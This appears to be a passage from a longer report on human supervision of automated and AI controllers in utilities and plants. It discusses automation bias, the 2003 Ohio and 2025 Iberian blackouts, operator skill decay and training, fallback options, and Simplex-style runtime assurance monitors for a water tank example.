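In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people catch the mistakes of an automated aid that is usually right. Students performed a simple simulated flying task while watching gauges, which were always right, for events that needed a response. Some students also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students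 followed the aid roughly two times in three.

Trained operators have more reason than students to check the gauges, but they experience failure much less often than the students did. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is seriously wrong, that is three or four errors a year, and with five crews sharing the shifts, the average crew would be on duty for less than one of them. People are also poor at long periods of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make things worse. A CAISO reviewer with three minutes per outage request would feel that pressure.

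Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed in routine conditions, but the worse they performed when it failed. People also had a poorer grasp of the situation when the automation did more. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

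A forecast of tomorrow's wind and a recommendation of which switches to open are both only advice to a grid operator. With the recommendation, though, the operator no longer has to think through the alternatives to reach a decision. Some of the difficulty of supervising a learned controller may therefore arise before the company lets it operate the grid directly.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 300 measured effects from over 100 experiments, comparing each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the better of the two scored 80 on a test where scores had a standard deviation of 10, the combination would score about 78. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry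 out and update as new studies appear, estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations performed better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A controller that is usually right falls into the second case. The combination likely does worse there because a person whose judgment is weaker than the AI's can't reliably tell which outputs to overrule.

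These results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system must improve it, but they are weaker evidence against human supervision than they appear. They compare the person and system together with whichever does better alone, and a company may not know in advance which that will be when the weather is unfamiliar. Average scores also treat all errors similarly, while companies employ control room supervisors largely to catch the rare error that floods a street or blacks out a city. An operator who slightly lowers average performance but prevents one such event could easily be worth having.

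### Ohio, August 2003

AI did not cause either of the two blackouts described next. They are useful because investigators reconstructed what operators could see and how long they had to respond, to the minute in one case and to fractions of a second in the other.

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on software that raised an alarm when a line tripped or a voltage went outside its limits. Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting correct data, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Operators could have found any lost line by going through the screens one at a time, but they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy had no separate system to warn them that the alarm program had failed.

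Over the next hour and a half, there were many clues that the alarms had failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, telephoned to say that a shared line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54, and IT staff were paged automatically. They restarted one server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms had come back. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59. Paper charts in the control room showed flat lines.

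Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and went out of service, although none was carrying more than its rated load. At 15:42 an operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working. Operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm failure, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). The uncontrolled cascade of failures began at about 16:06.

The operators therefore had 51 minutes between the last alarm and the first line failure, and another hour before the cascade. Until near the end, their main problem was an inaccurate picture of the grid, not a lack of time. They took the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. This was an omission error much like the students', except that the operators relied on fixed software instead of the aid.

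By 15:42 the operators had 24 minutes left to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the area had no spare generation, so only cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron could have relieved the local lines. Few operators would readily do that based on information they had only just begun to trust.

MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to provide a second layer of supervision, but unrelated faults weakened that layer too on the same afternoon. Its software ran automatically every five minutes to estimate the state of the grid and test what would happen if another line failed. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix a data error, forgot to switch them on again, and went to lunch. Another data error then kept the software from working, and the tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04.

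### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people, left far less time. The problem was high voltage, which makes power stations disconnect themselves to protect their equipment. Many stations in Spain had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that grid companies use to raise or lower voltage. When one of these stations disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and made the next disconnection more likely.

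Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain they connected them by hand. The timeline below combines the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A* with the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators.

| Time | On the grid | Response |
|---|---|---|
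| 12:03 to 12:08 | Frequency and voltage swing back and forth | Operators reduce exports to France, connect five lines and disconnect four reactors |
| 12:16 to 12:25 | The swings return, then die away by 12:22 | Operators reduce exports again, connect two lines and disconnect four more reactors |
| 12:26 to 12:28 | Voltage has been rising since 12:22 | Operators connect five reactors |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rises across the whole network | Operators cannot connect more reactors in time |
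| 12:32:57 to 12:33:18 | About 2,000 megawatts of generation disconnects in three main steps | Protection equipment acts by itself |
| 12:33:20.6 to 12:33:22.0 | Frequency falls from 49 to 48 hertz | Relays disconnect customers in stages |

These operators were attentive, but working by hand, they were always a few minutes behind. Voltage began to rise at 12:22. At 12:24 they were still disconnecting two reactors in response to the earlier low voltage, and they did not connect the first one until 12:26. According to the government's list, they disconnected eight reactors and reconnected five. When voltage rose again at 12:32, they had 57 seconds before the first large group of power plants went offline. About 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was in use at that point, according to ENTSO-E, and there was too little time to connect the rest.

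Other remedies were even slower. The operators had looked for a gas-fired unit in the south to help control voltage, but the fastest needed 90 minutes to start. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that Portugal's grid operator had agreed to a reduction in flows, but only from 12:45.

The operators also lacked some of the information they needed. According to pv magazine, they had no live display of the difference between the reactive power the grid required and what power stations were supplying. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, said it had planned the day assuming every station would meet its obligations. The government's report found that nearly all the stations assigned to control voltage did not perform as expected. An association of power companies disputes this and blames Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few such stations.

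At the end, frequency fell from 49 to 48 hertz in 1.44 seconds, more than twice as fast as in the worked example. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations, even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, although by the formula, doubling H would double the time available. The relays that disconnect customers worked as intended, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation, and cutting demand does nothing to lower a high voltage.

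The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. A fixed algorithm could do this by connecting a reactor whenever voltage stays above a set level for a set number of seconds. So although the Iberian blackout is a good reason to automate this particular task, it does little to justify using a learned model.

### Remedies and how well they work

Many proposals for better oversight begin with explanations, like those that NESO's control room insisted on. Gaube and colleagues conclude from the research that explanations have limited effect and don't guarantee that a person will understand the system or intervene reliably. The experiments they cite had mixed results. Non-specialist physicians benefited from explanations of correct advice about X-rays, but in a study of hiring decisions, explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice.

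Explanations are probably useful to a plant operator when they name something the operator can check. Given the explanation "The valve is open because the level is 1.9 metres", the operator can look at the tank, though the explanation doesn't prove that the controller is right. A chart of the forty inputs that influenced a decision is much less help in deciding what to check.

Displaying the model's confidence helps if that confidence tends to be low when the model is wrong. Suppose the model marks 5 per cent of its decisions as uncertain, and these include 80 per cent of its errors. An operator who reviews only the marked decisions checks one in twenty and has a chance to catch four errors in five. If the marked decisions include only 10 per cent of the errors, the display does harm, because it encourages the operator to ignore the other 90 per cent. A company can find out which case it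 has by checking old decisions, but not from the confidence figures alone. A stuck sensor with a plausible reading may not lower those figures at all.

Independent sensors deal with that problem, provided they don't share a power supply, a data link or a maintenance error with the originals. But operators can still reject the evidence, as FirstEnergy's did in Ohio when AEP's equipment at the other end of the line supplied the independent reading they needed. It would be safer to decide beforehand what happens when two sources disagree. For example, if two level sensors on the tank differ by more than 10 centimetres, the software could close the inlet and keep it closed until someone has inspected the tank.

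The same reasoning applies when an alarm system goes silent. A program could send a test alarm every minute, and a separate, very simple device could sound a buzzer when one fails to arrive. In Ohio that would have exposed the fault by about 14:16, some 50 minutes before the first line failed.

People miss some errors when they watch one decision at a time. A solar forecast that is 300 megawatts too low on sunny afternoons looks like a chance error on any single day. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. Operators stop or change individual outputs. Developers study records over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance staff check that the company meets its legal and contractual duties, and can require changes.

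They tried this framework on four fields, including air traffic control, which has long used several layers that work at different speeds. Controllers plan minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart. If two aircraft still seem likely to come too close, software on the ground warns the controller, typically a minute or two beforehand. In the last half-minute or so, a collision-avoidance system on board tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each layer takes over at about the point where the one before it would be too slow, which applies the time condition as a design rule. A plant with a learned controller could divide the work similarly among its engineers, operators and interlocks.

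### When the check adds an error

Safety layers can also contradict each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The German investigators' 2004 report describes a lone controller in Zurich covering two workstations while the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines were out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. With less than a minute left, the Zurich controller told one crew to descend. Seconds later, that crew's on-board system gave an instruction to climb, while the other aircraft's system gave an instruction to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

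The on-board system was a fixed algorithm, and its advice was right. Without the air traffic controller's instruction, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. International rules now tell pilots to follow the on-board system when it conflicts with a controller. A utility similarly needs to decide, for each kind of action and well before an emergency, whether the operator or the AI controller should prevail, because an operator with seconds left cannot work that out.

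Gaube and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. How much this matters depends on a few numbers. Checking each decision is worthwhile if

p × h × C > (1 − p) × f × K

where p is the share of the controller's decisions that are wrong, h is the share of those that the operator catches, and f is the share of good decisions that the operator wrongly overrules. C is the cost of a wrong decision that goes through, and K is the cost of a needless override.

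Suppose the controller is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and the operator catches 80 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its good decisions. In 100,000 decisions, the operator prevents 80 errors and overrules 999 good decisions. These checks are worthwhile only if an error does at least about 12.5 times as much harm as a needless override. If the controller improves to one error in 10,000, the operator prevents 8 errors and makes about 1,000 needless overrides, so an error has to do about 125 times as much harm. Keeping the catch rate at 80 per cent is generous to the operator, since the experiments on automation bias suggest that it falls as the automation gets more reliable.

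The case for checking every decision weakens as controllers improve, unless the possible harm is severe, as it often is in a waterworks. A chlorine overdose could easily do thousands of times as much harm as an hour at the previous dose, so it would be worth having a person check large dosing changes even if nearly all of their interventions were unnecessary. Checking fan speeds in a cooling plant the same way would mostly waste energy and the operator's attention.

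A company can also improve the balance by making needless overrides less disruptive. If the stop button returns the tank to its PID loop at the last safe setpoint, a false alarm wastes only a little electricity, and the company can tell operators to press the button whenever they are in doubt. If stopping the controller means shutting down a power station, or setting two valves by hand for the rest of the night, operators will wait until they are sure and lose some of the time they need.

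## Do operators lose the skills they will need, and can practice keep them?

An operator who stops the model at Yokkaichi has to set two valves by hand, a job that nobody there has done regularly since 2022. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this kind of problem decades before companies let learned models run plants. Her argument has several steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
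2. Operators keep whatever is left, including taking over when the automation fails.
3. They used to learn the process by running it every day, and they no longer do.
4. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than usual and have less.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

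The argument holds only if routine work prepares people for unusual events and a person, not a second automatic system, will have to take over. Bainbridge supports the first condition by arguing that operators can invent a response to a new situation only if they understand the process, and that this understanding develops only through use.

### Three different losses

Operators can lose their manual skill, their mental model of the process, and their judgement about when to take over. The town's water tank shows how these differ.

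Manual skill is mostly knowing how far to move a control and when. If the level takes a few minutes to respond to the valve, a practised operator opens the valve to about the right position and waits. One who is out of practice sees no response, opens it further, overshoots, and then closes it too far. Bainbridge adds that such operators can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

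A mental model is knowledge of how the parts affect one another. Suppose 10 litres a second flow into the tank and 6 flow out. In ten minutes the tank must gain 2,400 litres, so a level reading that hasn't moved is wrong. An operator who thinks this way can catch the stuck sensor without a second one. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such preparation.

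Learning to judge when to take over is harder because a good controller hides faults. If the town draws 4 litres a second and a pipe starts leaking another 1.5, the PID loop opens the valve from 40 to 55 per cent and keeps the level at 2 metres. An operator who used to set that valve would wonder why it was so far open, but one who has only watched the level would see nothing unusual. With a learned controller, even the experienced operator might assume the model had found a better setting.

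### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation and counting significant errors. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly with automation.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the main aids off. During the arrival phase, they strayed from an assigned altitude once in 48 opportunities with the autopilot and five times in 48 without it. The differences between conditions in this phase were not statistically significant.

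They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally follows the route, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing by at least two nautical miles. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more.

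During an abandoned landing, pilots who steered by hand but left the automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with two of 32 when they also controlled the thrust. Plant operators who turn off automation in stages may similarly be surprised by what the remaining layers do.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it doesn't show that inattention caused the loss. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating without the computer, so it shows what these pilots could no longer do reliably but not how much better they had once been. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a similar pattern, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their other flying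 skills.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the software arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

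That is a large drop within a few months, but AI may not be the only cause. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the old rate without it, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. If the only change had been that doctors lost skill when working alone, the rate with AI should probably have gone up. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI appears so effective in trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

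In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent for experienced doctors, and 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent for inexperienced doctors, whose rates did not differ significantly between the first and last phases.

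The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they had it, which suggests they never relied on it much. And the results are uncertain enough that their detection rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as much as the Polish doctors' did.

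### Experiments on process control

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, used a task much closer to control-room work. They spent two hours teaching 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant, which takes at least 13 steps. A week later, some students got a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help.

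The task had three versions. In the first, the steps never changed. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature, and in the third, students had to run two sequences at once. The table gives each group's average output in the third week as a share of its output after training.

| Task | No refresher | One test run | Four practice runs with the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 25% | 37% | 63% |
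| Steps that depend on a temperature | 5% | 39% | 28% |
| Two sequences at once | 9% | 33% | 68% |

The type of refresher, or the lack of one, explained about 13, 18 and 35 per cent of the variation in output on the three tasks, after allowing for earlier performance. A third type of refresher, written exercises without running the plant, worked about as well as the test run on two of the tasks. On the task that depended on a temperature, students who had done the written exercises produced almost nothing. This task required the most judgement, and students produced less than half of their original output on it whichever refresher they had.

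These percentages exaggerate how much the students forgot, because Frank and Kluge took each student's best of four runs after training and compared it with a single first attempt later. The comparison between groups is fairer. The students were also beginners, and a real operator would usually have written procedures to hand. But the students had gone only two weeks without practice, or one week after a refresher, while an operator may go years.

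In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested refresher training with 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry. Practising emergencies in virtual reality led to fewer errors and faster responses. They note that the industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

### How far this carries over to control rooms

The study of pilots is more worrying for control rooms than its title suggests. Control-room operators mostly type setpoints and click on switches, so the hand-eye skills that the pilots kept matter less to them. A large part of their job in an emergency depends on the skills the pilots did badly at, such as keeping track of a changing situation and working out which instrument is wrong.

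Operators have some advantages over pilots. Many plants change slowly enough for operators to consult a procedure or a colleague, whereas the researchers had told the co-pilot in the simulator not to offer advice. But pilots take off and land regularly even with automation, while an operator may never have restored a grid after a blackout.

The work in the colonoscopy studies resembles a different kind of operator work, searching many similar cases for a few problems. CAISO's outage reviewers do this when they read hundreds of requests that Genie has already checked. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days and found something in more than a fifth of the patients they saw then. A reviewer who always has Genie and rarely sees a dangerous request gets less practice than those doctors did.

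None of these studies measured working grid operators before and after a company introduced AI. Their results make it likely that diagnostic skill fades without use, but a utility can't use them to predict how much skill its own staff will lose or how soon.

### New skills, and who has them

Each step in automation also requires skills that operators did not need before.

| Step | What people must now be able to do | Who is best placed to do it |
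|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithms | Tell a faulty sensor from a real change, and run a loop by hand | Operators and control engineers |
| Advice from a learned model | Check a forecast against the weather and its recent errors, and recognise drift | Operators for today's error, analysts for a pattern over weeks |
| Learned controller | Recognise unusual behaviour, write limits, and judge a retrained model | Operators, process engineers and instrument technicians |
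| Language model or agent | Check the sources and age of the data, and notice what an answer leaves out | Operators and outage planners, with IT staff for the logs |

Some of these skills are not part of any one person's job. In the commercial cooling experiment, for example, only someone who understood both the faulty sensor and the model could have foreseen that recalibrating the sensor might cause a violation. Detecting drift also depends on two people, and the analyst who could find the pattern may not know that the operator on shift has been correcting the forecast.

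Operators need the old skills as well as the new ones, because they can't check an output against other evidence without a mental model of the plant. An operator can't tell that a demand forecast is implausible without knowing roughly how much demand to expect on a cold Monday morning. Yet advice gives operators less reason to work such things out. Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking and act more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves.

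She also wrote that a job reduced to monitoring is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, the night-shift operators would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. Doing so at least kept up their skills, though a company might regard it as a discipline problem.

### When experienced staff retire

Many of the people who learned to run plants without AI are approaching retirement. *Empowering next generation chemical engineers through immersive training*, an Indian Chemical News article that promotes a training technology, describes this as a generational shift in the chemical industry. One possible response is to let AI make up for the lost experience. La Javaness's grid assistant learns from operators' past decisions, and EPRI's alarm assistant gives novices longer explanations than it gives experts.

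Such tools can preserve what experienced people did and wrote down, but are less likely to preserve what they noticed and never recorded, such as the sound of a failing pump. The bigger problem is that newcomers never learn the plant without the AI, so they have little basis for recognising the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

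A workforce can lose the skill of running a plant by hand without anyone noticing. Suppose a plant has 20 operators, and the two longest-serving retire and are replaced each year. Five years after a learned controller takes over, half the operators have run the process by hand, so every shift can still include one who knows how, but after ten years none of them have. The controller may have worked perfectly throughout, which would make the loss even harder to notice.

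The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more with AI and showed no loss of skill afterwards, but this does not settle the concern because each had done at least 100 examinations without AI before the study began. Casner and colleagues similarly caution that their findings about hand flying may not hold for pilots who receive less basic training. Both studies suggest that people should learn the work unaided first.

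A utility could build this into training fairly cheaply. A trainee could run the tank by hand on a simulator before using the optimiser. Later, the trainee could write down a valve setting or switching plan before seeing the model's choice, then discuss the difference with an experienced colleague. The staged handover at Yokkaichi gave operators a similar chance, but they already knew the job.

### Simulator drills

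Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach operators the basic behaviour of a process, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A company that has trained a controller by reinforcement learning may already have a suitable simulator. But the simulator's errors will affect operators' training as well as the controller's, and it may be least accurate in the emergencies that operators most need to practise.

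The choice of faults to practise matters as much as the simulator. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. At a waterworks, one such strategy is to compare inflow with outflow.

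Trainees should also see the AI fail in more than one way. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training later overlooked fewer faults when the alarm stayed silent, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A drill with only missed alarms would therefore address only half of automation bias. These failures should be staged in a simulator, because Bainbridge warned that deliberately making the real automation fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it.

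### Running the plant by hand

Bainbridge's first suggestion for keeping manual skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Because they are running the real plant, this also shows whether the valves, displays and procedures still work. It reduces efficiency somewhat and adds some risk.

The Yokkaichi figures allow a rough estimate of how much efficiency would be lost to manual practice. The model uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control did. If each of five crews ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, or 40 of about 730 hours in total, the monthly steam use covered by the 40 per cent figure would rise by about 3.7 per cent. Each crew would make about 32 adjustments in its shift. The company would give up only a small part of its saving, although it might also make some product outside its specification.

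Other work needs a different kind of manual practice. At CAISO, five reviewers could each check ten outage requests a day before seeing what Genie had marked. At three and a half minutes per request, this would take about three hours of staff time a day. The checks would also let CAISO estimate how often Genie misses a bad request.

A utility would normally schedule practice in manual operation for quiet periods, because doing it during a storm could endanger customers. In quiet periods, operators learn how the plant normally behaves but not how to handle the plant in an emergency, so a company still needs simulators. Companies with both automated and less automated sites could also rotate staff between them, but knowledge of one plant may not carry over fully to the next.

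### How often, and who checks

North American grid operators keep their NERC certification by completing hours of continuing education, including simulation exercises. Those hours don't show whether an operator could manage a shift without the learned forecast, unless the simulations include such a shift.

Aviation also has rules about recent experience. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying by instruments, which requires more thinking. A utility could similarly require a drill from anyone who has not run a process manually for a set time.

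The right interval between practice sessions probably varies by task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review of medical skills, reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while the skill of inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The review's evidence was inconsistent even for similar periods. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76 per cent of their gain in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors after a year.

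A company can find out how often its operators need refresher training by testing them before each session. A test afterwards shows only that the training worked. If operators still do well after six months, the company can try nine, and if many fail, it can try three.

### Skills that a company can let go

It would be wasteful for operators to keep practising every old skill. Nobody expects grid operators to do a governor's job by hand. Bainbridge accepted that very fast failures need an automatic response, and she recommended automatic shutdown when shutdown is simple and cheap. Operators also lose the benefits of automation while they practise by hand. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people did better at a supervisory control task with automated aids than by hand.

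A rough calculation can help with less obvious cases. If 20 operators each spend an hour a month on a drill, and an hour costs $80, the programme costs $19,200 a year, excluding any simulator. If the company expects to need the skill once in 20 years, the drills pay for themselves if they prevent at least $384,000 of harm on that occasion. They may not prevent that much at a wastewater plant that can safely run on its old timers for a week. At a waterworks that could lose its supply to a city, they would prevent many times that amount, enough to justify the programme even if the skill were needed far less often than once in 20 years.

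The calculation applies to one skill at a time, and some skills are useful in many kinds of failure. A water company with a reliable backup controller could reasonably stop teaching operators to hold the tank level by hand. It would have much less reason to stop teaching them to compare inflow with outflow, which takes minutes to practise and can reveal a faulty sensor no matter what is controlling the valve.

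## What can a plant fall back on when the AI fails?

When an AI system fails, a company can switch to a backup controller, have operators run the plant by hand from the control room, have staff run it by hand on site, or shut it down. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that every process that uses AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. A plant can revert only to the options that still exist when the AI fails.

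| Fallback | Equipment that must still work | People, procedures and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler automation | The old controller, connected and correctly tuned, with sensors it can trust | An engineer who can tell whether it is behaving |
| Manual control from the control room | Screens, remotely operated valves and breakers, communications | Enough operators on shift, a written procedure, recent practice |
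| Manual control on site | Handwheels, local gauges and panels, vehicles, radios | Staff within reach of each site who know its equipment |
| Safe shutdown | The safety layer, and storage or another supply for customers | A procedure for stopping, and one for starting again |

The right fallback depends on what has failed, so a company can't always take these in order. If a learned controller on the town's water tank has drifted, the old PID loop can take over. If the level sensor is stuck, the PID loop will overfill the tank too, so someone has to read a separate gauge. If the data link is down, that person has to be at the tank.

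Manual control also takes more people than a control room usually has. Suppose a plant has 40 loops, and each needs a one-minute adjustment every 15 minutes. That is 160 minutes of work an hour, which takes three operators who do nothing else. A plant that normally has one operator on shift can run perhaps a third of its loops by hand.

Shutdown is a good last resort for a chemical reactor, but less so for a public service. A waterworks can stop its pumps only until its stored water runs out. A town that draws 4 litres a second would empty a full 144-cubic-metre tank in ten hours. A complete shutdown of a power grid is a blackout, so relays disconnect only some customers.

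Simpler automation can serve some people better than the AI it replaces. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) defines fallbacks for several city systems. For traffic signals, the fallback is a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulation with synthetic data, overriding an adaptive controller in favour of this timetable cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 to 56 seconds and added 6 seconds to the average vehicle delay.

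### Automatic switching

An operator may be too slow to start the fallback, so engineers have developed methods, known as runtime assurance, that let software start it. The best known is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

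A Simplex system has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them controls the plant. On the tank, the advanced controller could be a learned model and the baseline the old PID loop. Every few seconds:

1. The learned model proposes a valve opening.
2. The monitor works out where the level and the valve could be by the next check if the proposal goes ahead.
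3. If the baseline could still prevent an overflow from there, the proposal goes through.
4. If it could not, the baseline takes over now.

The monitor checks whether a proposed command would leave the plant in a state from which the baseline can recover, not whether the command is a good one. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that judging quality is often impossible for a complex controller, and also unnecessary. A command that wastes electricity can go through if it passes the recovery check.

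The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the advanced controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. This suits a learned model that a company retrains every month, or every day as in the commercial cooling experiments.

The advanced controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up. A utility could use a similar monitor to protect a plant from mistakes by operators who have to run it by hand and are out of practice.

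### Why the switch has to come early

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and a rim at 3 metres. The inlet valve lets in 10 litres a second when fully open and takes 60 seconds to close. It is night, and nobody is drawing water.

If the valve is open by a fraction v, water enters at 10v litres a second and the valve needs 60v seconds to close. The average inflow while it closes is 5v litres a second, so another 300v² litres enter and raise the level by 0.15v² metres. The baseline can prevent an overflow only if

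level + 0.15 × v² < 3

At 2.9 metres with the valve 40 per cent open, the sum is 2.924, and the tank is safe. At the same level with the valve fully open, the sum is 3.05, and about 100 litres will go over the rim whatever any controller does. The tank hasn't overflowed yet in either case, so a monitor that detects only overflows would give the same reading for both. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

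The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks. If it checks every ten seconds, a fully open valve can add 100 litres between checks, raising the level by 5 centimetres. Under the simplest safe rule, the monitor assumes this worst case and hands over at 3.00 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 2.80 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the plant can change and the length of each time step. Engineers would also leave some room for sensor error.

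This margin keeps the learned model from using the top 20 centimetres of the tank, which it might have filled with cheap water at night. If the company bought a valve that closes in 20 seconds, the closing allowance would fall from 15 centimetres to 5, and the handover level would rise to 2.90 metres. A better fallback gives the AI more freedom. Sha describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should fly only in conditions where the simpler controller could take over.

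By this standard, one of the triggers for handover in the commercial cooling experiments came too late, because it fired only after a reading had exceeded its limit. That matters little for cooling, but the same rule would work poorly for chlorine.

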